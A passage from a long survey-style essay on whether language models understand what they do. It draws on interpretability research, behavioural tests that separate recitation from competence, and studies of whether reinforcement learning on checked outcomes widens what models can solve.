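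Nikankin and colleagues, whose results Beckmann and Queloz summarise, also found that language models add with a collection of heuristics. Some estimate the range in which the sum lies. Others find the sum's remainder after division by a particular number. The remainder after division by 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the remainder after division by 10 is its last digit. Finding a remainder is a small case of clock addition, so not all the heuristics are shallow. But unlike in Nanda's network, no single method produces the answer. A person who adds by carrying can use the same procedure on numbers of any length, but a combination of estimates and last digits that works for two-digit numbers may fail on longer ones.

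### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues used a rhyming couplet to test whether a model pretrained to predict one token at a time can also consider later tokens. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model, Haiku, ended the second line with "rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which led to a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them worked only at the line break. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

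"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan or the method missed some of the plans. The result still resembles the finding that Leela's chess network uses information about later moves. It shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce one that prepares for a token several words away.

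### Several mechanisms in one model

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses several parallel paths for almost every prompt, as it does for Dallas and for addition. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path starts from his name and makes "basketball" more likely, while another starts from the word "sport" and makes sports in general more likely.

Some mechanisms don't depend on particular words. One simple circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and favours whatever followed it. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in an article, the circuit favours "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears. It also works on random sequences of tokens, for which an n-gram model would have no counts.

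Beckmann and Queloz describe a more systematic test by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the parameters that matter for many kinds of text from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group greatly reduced the model's ability to recite passages and to answer factual questions from memory. The model mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions when given a text containing the answer. This agrees with Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models retrieve facts and apply procedures in different ways.

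Mechanisms inside a language model can also conflict. Language models contain a circuit that follows the form of a logical argument, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, for example if they classify apples as institutions. Other mechanisms respond to the argument's content and can outweigh this circuit.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers have more recently studied which of its internal representations a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures the average effect, across many contexts, of a given pattern of internal activity on what the model later writes (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts that the model is ready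 to mention, whether or not it does. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

The same representation in the J-space can serve many tasks. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but according to Anthropic it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

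The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small part of its activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Haiku's false account of how it adds would make sense if its arithmetic were automatic in this way, but that is a guess. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited their commentary, and the researchers changed their report partly in response to the pair's questions, so the commentary is expert criticism rather than an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example with an openly available model, notes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

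### How much of a model the methods cover

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Each autoencoder left up to 35% of the variation in one layer's activity unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that just under half of the features seem interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting.

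An interpretable feature may also come from the method used to find it rather than from anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from networks with random parameters. Unless researchers also test a feature by intervening on it, a plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned.

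Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in Haiku by building a replacement model with 30 million features, then checked their conclusions on the original. The replacement doesn't explain how Haiku selects which earlier tokens to use, and it reproduces the rest of Haiku's computation imperfectly. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are.

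Both Claude models had also had further training after pretraining. Templeton and colleagues say their method works on the pretrained model too, but the published examples don't show which stage of training produced a given feature.

### From mechanism to understanding

A sceptic could accept these findings and still deny that they are evidence of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection that starts from compression:

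1. The text a model learns from is the product of a complicated process involving bridges, cities, people's moods and much else.
2. Any system that predicts such text efficiently must summarise it with internal variables.
3. To be efficient, those variables must correlate with things in the process that produced the text.
4. So a variable that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge is what we should expect from any good compressor, and its existence doesn't show that the model represents the bridge.

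The objection shows why sensitivity and specificity aren't enough. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a genuine representation must also help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. They think the bridge feature meets this condition because steering it changes the output.

The Texas features meet the condition more clearly than the bridge feature does. They explain how the model gets the right capital, and exchanging them for California features makes it give California's capital. The features for adding 6 and 9 likewise explain how the model gets the right sum in several kinds of text. Steering the bridge feature is weaker evidence because it makes the model describe itself as a bridge, which isn't success at a task.

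This reply refutes the claim that the variables are only correlates. A critic can still say, as with the vector for "bat", that the Texas features connect words only with other words. That objection is weak on Freeborn's account, because he counts this kind of compression towards understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have internal structures that work like important parts of human understanding, and that models can no longer be seen as mere collections of word statistics. But they call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. A language model has no comparable drive to simplify, and even when it contains a circuit for a general principle, cruder mechanisms may outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we can't tell from a model's success on a wide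 range of tasks alone whether it relied on principles or on many shallow rules.

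## Tests that separate recitation from competence

Researchers can also test, without looking inside a model, where its right answers come from. They write pairs of questions that need the same skill but differ in how familiar they are. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that recites should do much worse on the less familiar question.

Psychologists used the same idea in the early 1900s on a German horse called Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer but failed at the same arithmetic when the questioner didn't, because he was watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a warning and says she wants researchers to test AI systems with methods adapted from the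 study of babies and animals, since psychologists can't assume that those minds work like an adult's either.

A lower score on the unfamiliar question doesn't prove recitation. The question may be harder, for people as well as for the system, or the system may have misread it.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, not 62 as in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but nearly all the sums in a model's training text are in base 10.

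To check that a model had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, passed 90% of these checks, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9. An early version of Claude fell from 99.8% to 0.2%, but it passed fewer than half of the checks, so it may not have understood what base 9 was.

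GPT-4 did somewhat better in base 9 when told to work step by step, and much better when also shown worked examples.

| Base | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. One would expect this if familiarity matters.

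Wu and colleagues stress that the examples didn't close the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16, and that each further example helped less. But the improvement is evidence of competence. There are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have been able to follow a general procedure that it often failed to use without the examples.

Results on other tasks were similarly mixed. When the researchers rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. It fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when GPT-4 had to predict what programs would do in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Conditions that made the ordinary task harder usually made the altered one harder too, which suggests that the two require some of the same skill. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning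 and reciting are the ends of a continuum.

They didn't give the tests to people, but they suspect that people would also do worse under time pressure and would catch up if they had long enough. They also concede that base 9 sums may be slightly harder because the answers have more digits on average. But some of the altered tasks probably appeared in the training text, which would make the true effect of unfamiliarity larger than the one they measured.

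### School problems with changed details

Models may also remember particular questions. GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, has been copied widely online. If copies get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The method of solution stays the same, but a memorised answer no longer helps.

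GSM-Symbolic also includes a harder version of the test, which adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
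|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

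The drops in the third column are small, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) disputed the statistics behind them. A score on 100 problems is uncertain because a different 100 would have given a different score. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in scores between versions of the test as a sign of fragile reasoning, which is doubtful. If a model has an 80.7% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems will vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 4 points (less if some problems are much easier than others). Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

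Luck can't explain the drops in the last column. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a model that has learned to use all of them will usually be right. This habit would explain the mistake in the kiwi problem. It would also explain why o1-preview, given today's prices and told that they were 10% lower last year, took 10% off the bill. When given eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement, some of the weaker models improved a great deal, but others still failed.

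Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models can't reason logically and only replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results for GPT-4o support a narrower claim. The model solved 94.9% of the problems with new numbers, so it wasn't reciting answers, but it relied on a feature of school problems that has nothing to do with mathematics.

These scores are from 2024 models. People still often cite the paper, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about testing the frontier models of 2026, says its author had seen no later study showing that the problem had gone away. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so newer models may have trained on them. A high score would be more convincing on unpublished templates.

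### Answers that people seldom write

Changing a rule changes the task a little, so *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) kept the task the same and varied only how probable the correct answer was as text. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding an ordinary sentence takes as much work as decoding an unlikely string of words, yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was probable text and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

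McCoy and colleagues predicted this from the way developers train language models. One can express the idea as a formula:

p(answer, given the coded message) ∝ p(coded message, given the answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how probable it is as text. If a system decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. Now suppose the system is unsure, and the correct answer fits the code four times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as probable as text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

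Mistakes of this kind should be fluent, and GPT-4's often were. It decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," but the message said that something had not been exactly planned from the beginning. People also guess at probable words when they read bad handwriting, which is sensible when the letters are hard to make out. But a cipher contains all the information needed to decode it, so anyone who can follow the rule doesn't have to guess.

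GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when its letters were shifted 13 places, but failed when they were shifted 12. On the internet, a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common as a shift of 12. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that ciphers are useful because the most common shifts aren't the easiest. Counting back 12 letters takes one step fewer than counting back 13, so difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 failed. Similarly, it could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

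OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on unusual tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy, and from the second letter, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But it generated far more tokens before answering for the second-letter task. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

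The advantage of common tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but it did worse in reverse order when every word began with "i". If a model scores nearly 100% on both versions of a task, the test may be too easy to reveal a difference.

McCoy and colleagues had expected o1-preview to show both effects. OpenAI had trained it to reason, which should help it on such tasks, but had probably also trained it to predict text. McCoy and colleagues' results are some of the clearest behavioural evidence that the models they tested imitate, because the training objective affects performance even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. The results are also evidence of some competence, because a model that only produced probable text would almost never decode an improbable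 message.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

Exams cover only a tiny part of what a person could be asked about a subject, yet teachers trust them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people but may not work for language models.

People misunderstand a concept in a small number of regular ways. Suppose somebody thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku they write will be wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

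Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and f* is the right interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, S, for which the following holds:

if f is an interpretation a person might have, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly has understood it. But a system that interprets the concept in a way no person would might also answer them all correctly, and still get other questions about it wrong. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" names this failure after the fake villages of Russian legend. If the paper is right, passing an exam written for people shows that a model understands a concept only if any way the model might misunderstand it is one that people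 share.

To look for such cases, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

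The models failed 40% of the time both when they had to produce an example of a concept and when they had to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong about 27% of the time when they had to decide whether a given text was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

The researchers also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%.

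A broader version of this test started from questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. Across all the models, about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. The rate for o3-mini was 33%, no better than average. Mancoridis and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because a model that wrongly accepts its own mistake counts as consistent.

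The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about people. A person can also state something correctly without being able to use it, like the student of Go who has memorised a sentence about two eyes. So a definition may not be a keystone for people either. The researchers considered this and also required the models to classify several examples correctly, but this raised the measured understanding only modestly. However, the standard was strict, because a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and one that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 35% of the time.

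They also didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts fail to apply them, though they judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. This is easy to believe about rhymes but harder to believe about psychological biases, which the models had to identify in posts from a Reddit forum. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something only because one has already invested in it) can still miss it in a stranger's story.

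If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, their failures also need to be interpreted differently. A person who can't find a rhyme for a simple word probably doesn't know what rhyme is. The same failure in GPT-4o may come from one faulty mechanism among several, especially as it could tell that the word it chose didn't rhyme. The results are therefore better evidence that these models had patchy understanding than that they had none.

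### Easier puzzles and longer puzzles

Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out that their altered tasks were harder than the originals. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making well-known puzzles easier. In one classic puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. In a trivial version, the boat might have room for all three. A system reciting the famous solution would still take the goat across first and come back for the others.

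The models, including reasoning models, solved the original puzzles very well but tended to fail the trivial versions. Malek and colleagues trace the errors to memorising the originals. The trivial versions are easier, so difficulty can't explain the failures. However, a hurried person might also recognise the famous puzzle and stop reading, and a model may treat an odd detail as the user's mistake and answer the question the user seems to have meant.

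The researchers also generated simple tasks automatically, including counting, logic and travel planning, and could make them longer without making any single step harder. The models often failed these too.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study by Apple researchers, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on four kinds of puzzle, and increased the puzzles' length to make them harder. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds of model scored zero, although the reasoning models could solve longer puzzles before they failed.

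*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the scores did not distinguish reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. Models had to list every move despite a limit on output length. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, so a score of zero on them doesn't measure ability. The comment recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which would separate knowing a method from carrying it out.

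One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, shows why the length of a solution matters. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for a player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
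|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

The success rate can therefore collapse to zero even if the player is as good at each move in a long puzzle as in a short one. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would also take about 330,000 tokens, as much text as two or three novels.

These objections undermine the claim that the collapse reveals a fundamental limit on reasoning, but they don't show that the models understood the puzzles. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi can state a short rule that works for any number of disks, and can check each move against it. Asking a model for the rule, or for a program that prints the moves, would come closer to measuring this understanding. The rule is in many textbooks, though, so a test would need a new puzzle to exclude recitation.

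### How quickly failures go out of date

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games without instructions. A player has to try things to find out what the actions do and what the goal is, so there is no well-known task to recite. People can solve all the games, while the best AI system at release scored 0.50%.

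By late July the best score was about 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A conclusion from the March scores that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game would have been out of date within six months. The much older failures at base 9 arithmetic and school problems are even weaker evidence about current models.

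People disagree about what Astra's score means. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's context, the text available to it while playing. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. Gary Marcus denies that Astra has it.

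The two scores are for different systems. On Freeborn's account, fixed software that runs automatically can be part of the system that understands, so one could credit the higher score to Astra and its harness together. But people designed the harness, just as DeepMind supplied AlphaGo Zero with the rules of Go, and some of the success may be due to the harness's designers.

Recitation does not easily explain either score, because the foundation tests models on games it has not made public. But once a test becomes well known, developers can train their models on similar games. A high score then shows that a model can handle new games of that kind, and only a different kind of test can show how far the ability extends beyond those games.

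## Whether training on outcomes takes models beyond human text

A program can determine who has won a game of Go even if nobody has written down the winning moves. Similarly, when developers train a "reasoning" model, a program marks the model's answers to mathematics problems or tests its code.

### Learning from a checker

The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, by sampling.
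2. The checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it usually looks only at the final answer, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. The training program works out how far each reward is from the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

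Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version called GRPO, which gives each solution a score, A, and uses it to change the parameters:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

change ∝ gradient of log p(solution) × A

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to avoid this by moving training from easier problems to harder ones.

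DeepMind used nearly the same rule to train AlphaGo's policy network through self-play, with a win or loss in place of A. In both cases the system tries something and changes according to the result, without anyone having to show it a good example.

The rules of Go determine who wins each game, but most writing has no such test. An automatic checker can mark a sum or a computer program, but not a eulogy or political advice. For such writing, developers rely on people's ratings. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that these ratings don't measure anything equivalent to winning. He imagined training AlphaGo by asking people which of two board positions they liked better, then rewarding the program for positions that a network predicted people would like. The program would learn to produce positions that people like, which might not help it win.

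Self-play also gave AlphaGo an opponent that improved along with it, whereas a fixed set of problems becomes easier as a language model learns. AlphaGo Zero used search to find stronger moves than its network would have chosen alone, while a language model trained on outcomes usually learns only from its own attempts.

Another difference is that AlphaGo Zero began with random play. A language model that chose tokens at random would almost never earn a reward, so developers start from a pretrained model. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits the model. It makes success possible, but nearly everything the model generates will resemble text it was already likely to produce. Most departures from such text are nonsense and earn no reward. Training on outcomes may therefore only reinforce what the model could already write.

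### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers test this idea with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, called pass@64, is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. On a test that allowed only one attempt, the model would usually fail and seem unable to solve the problem.

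Suppose a test has two problems, and the pretrained model solves each 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one 60% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

| Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 53% |

The trained model is six times better with one attempt and much worse with 64. Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 problems that it had not trained on.

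| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same crossover appeared in other models and in tests of programming and of reasoning about images. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a pretrained model solved 23 with many attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

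Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in that contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning and read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining ones. For five of six such problems, the pretrained model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

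The narrowing recalls AlphaGo, whose search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one trained by self-play.

Imitation did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of problems a small model could solve. A version of Qwen trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than the original, however many attempts each was given. On this evidence, imitating a stronger model gave the small model new methods, while reinforcement learning made it more reliable.

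Still, pass@k can make a gain look less important than it is. A student who solved each problem only once in twenty attempts, and couldn't tell which attempt was right, would fail an exam. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would produce a correct solution. The more attempts a pretrained model needs, the less it means to say that it already had the ability. They think 128 to 1,024 attempts is few enough for a fair comparison.

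### Does longer training help?

Some researchers replied that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained long enough. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve problems they previously could not, particularly where the starting model was weak. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concludes that early training favours solutions to which the model already gives a high probability, which can narrow the range of solutions it produces, and that prolonged training encourages it to explore others.

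Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found the opposite order in a model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt success rate kept improving. They call these stages "discovery" and "sharpening", but describe the discovered abilities as dormant since pretraining. The two studies used different models and methods, so neither order is likely to hold generally.

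There is also reason to expect pass@k to fall even if a model is learning something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so reduce its success on other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, the success rate with one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

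Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the pretrained model had failed 256 times. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Part of this change must be due to chance, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 46% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the pretrained model's on difficult tests. With no successes to reinforce, this training could only make the observed wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other approaches.

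### Old skills in new combinations

A new solution may consist entirely of familiar steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught the model each one separately. The model then had to combine them. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc".

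Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions taught the model to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model on the same data with next-token prediction produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post that reinforcement learning on the separate functions didn't teach the model to combine them either.

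Other studies also indicate that practising combinations is important. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and that their accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when a problem required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

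Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical. They studied a small model that did arithmetic with invented symbols, and saw no new strategy emerge in any of their experiments. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. A model first trained only on forward solutions levelled off at about 60% accuracy during reinforcement learning, and one first trained only on backward solutions levelled off at about 50%. A model first trained on both learned which to use for which problem and exceeded 95%.

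Their model also got better at long chains of steps, but they class this as improving a strategy it already had, whereas Yuan and colleagues would probably call it a new skill. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. AlphaGo only made legal moves that people already knew, but its choice of move in a particular position surprised them. By that standard, an unfamiliar combination of known steps can be a discovery. These experiments give little support to the stronger claim that a model invents a method it could not assemble from what it already knew.

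### Newer measurements

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the improvement from reinforcement learning into three parts:

improvement = finishing + reliability + reach

Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. "Finishing" means answering before the model runs out of tokens, and "reliability" means being right more often once it finishes. "Reach" is the number of problems that only the trained model solved minus the number that only the starting model solved, counting a problem only if the other model finished eight times without a correct answer.

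When the token limit was tight, finishing answers within it accounted for 82% of the change. In one comparison, the starting model scored 44% and the trained model 68% with 4,000 tokens, but the starting model reached 80% with 64,000. For ProRL v2, a later model from the prolonged-training approach, the whole gain on physics came from finishing, at the limit its developers used in training. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

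These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning often lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before, but they have limits. Eighteen of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all 20 were trained from models that already reasoned at length.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception. Its model writes program specifications, which state what a program should do in a form that a computer can check. After fine-tuning on the task, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.3%. Under the same limit, the model solved 33 problems that it had not solved before reinforcement learning and failed one that it had.

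At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve. In its main test, which had 30 problems, pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked for the choices that make a trained model better. A pretrained model wrote solutions, but the trained model chose a few of the tokens. This kept most of the improvement in accuracy, and with 256 attempts the combination solved more problems than the trained model did. In one contest problem, the pretrained model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checked for it. Making the pretrained model's most likely solutions even more likely did not consistently produce the same gain. The trained model had apparently learned when to do something the pretrained model seldom did, which a vote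 among the pretrained model's usual answers would not have supplied.

### Training without human problems

People still wrote many of the problems in these experiments. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, describes a method that uses no human-written problems. A language model writes a short computer program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises three tasks: predicting an output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. It earns one reward for correct answers and another for setting problems that it solves only some of the time.

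Running the program checks the answers, as a referee would, and the second reward keeps the problems at a suitable difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play. But the method is less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests. Although it uses no human-written problems, it still depends on human data, because the model has already learned from human text how to write programs.

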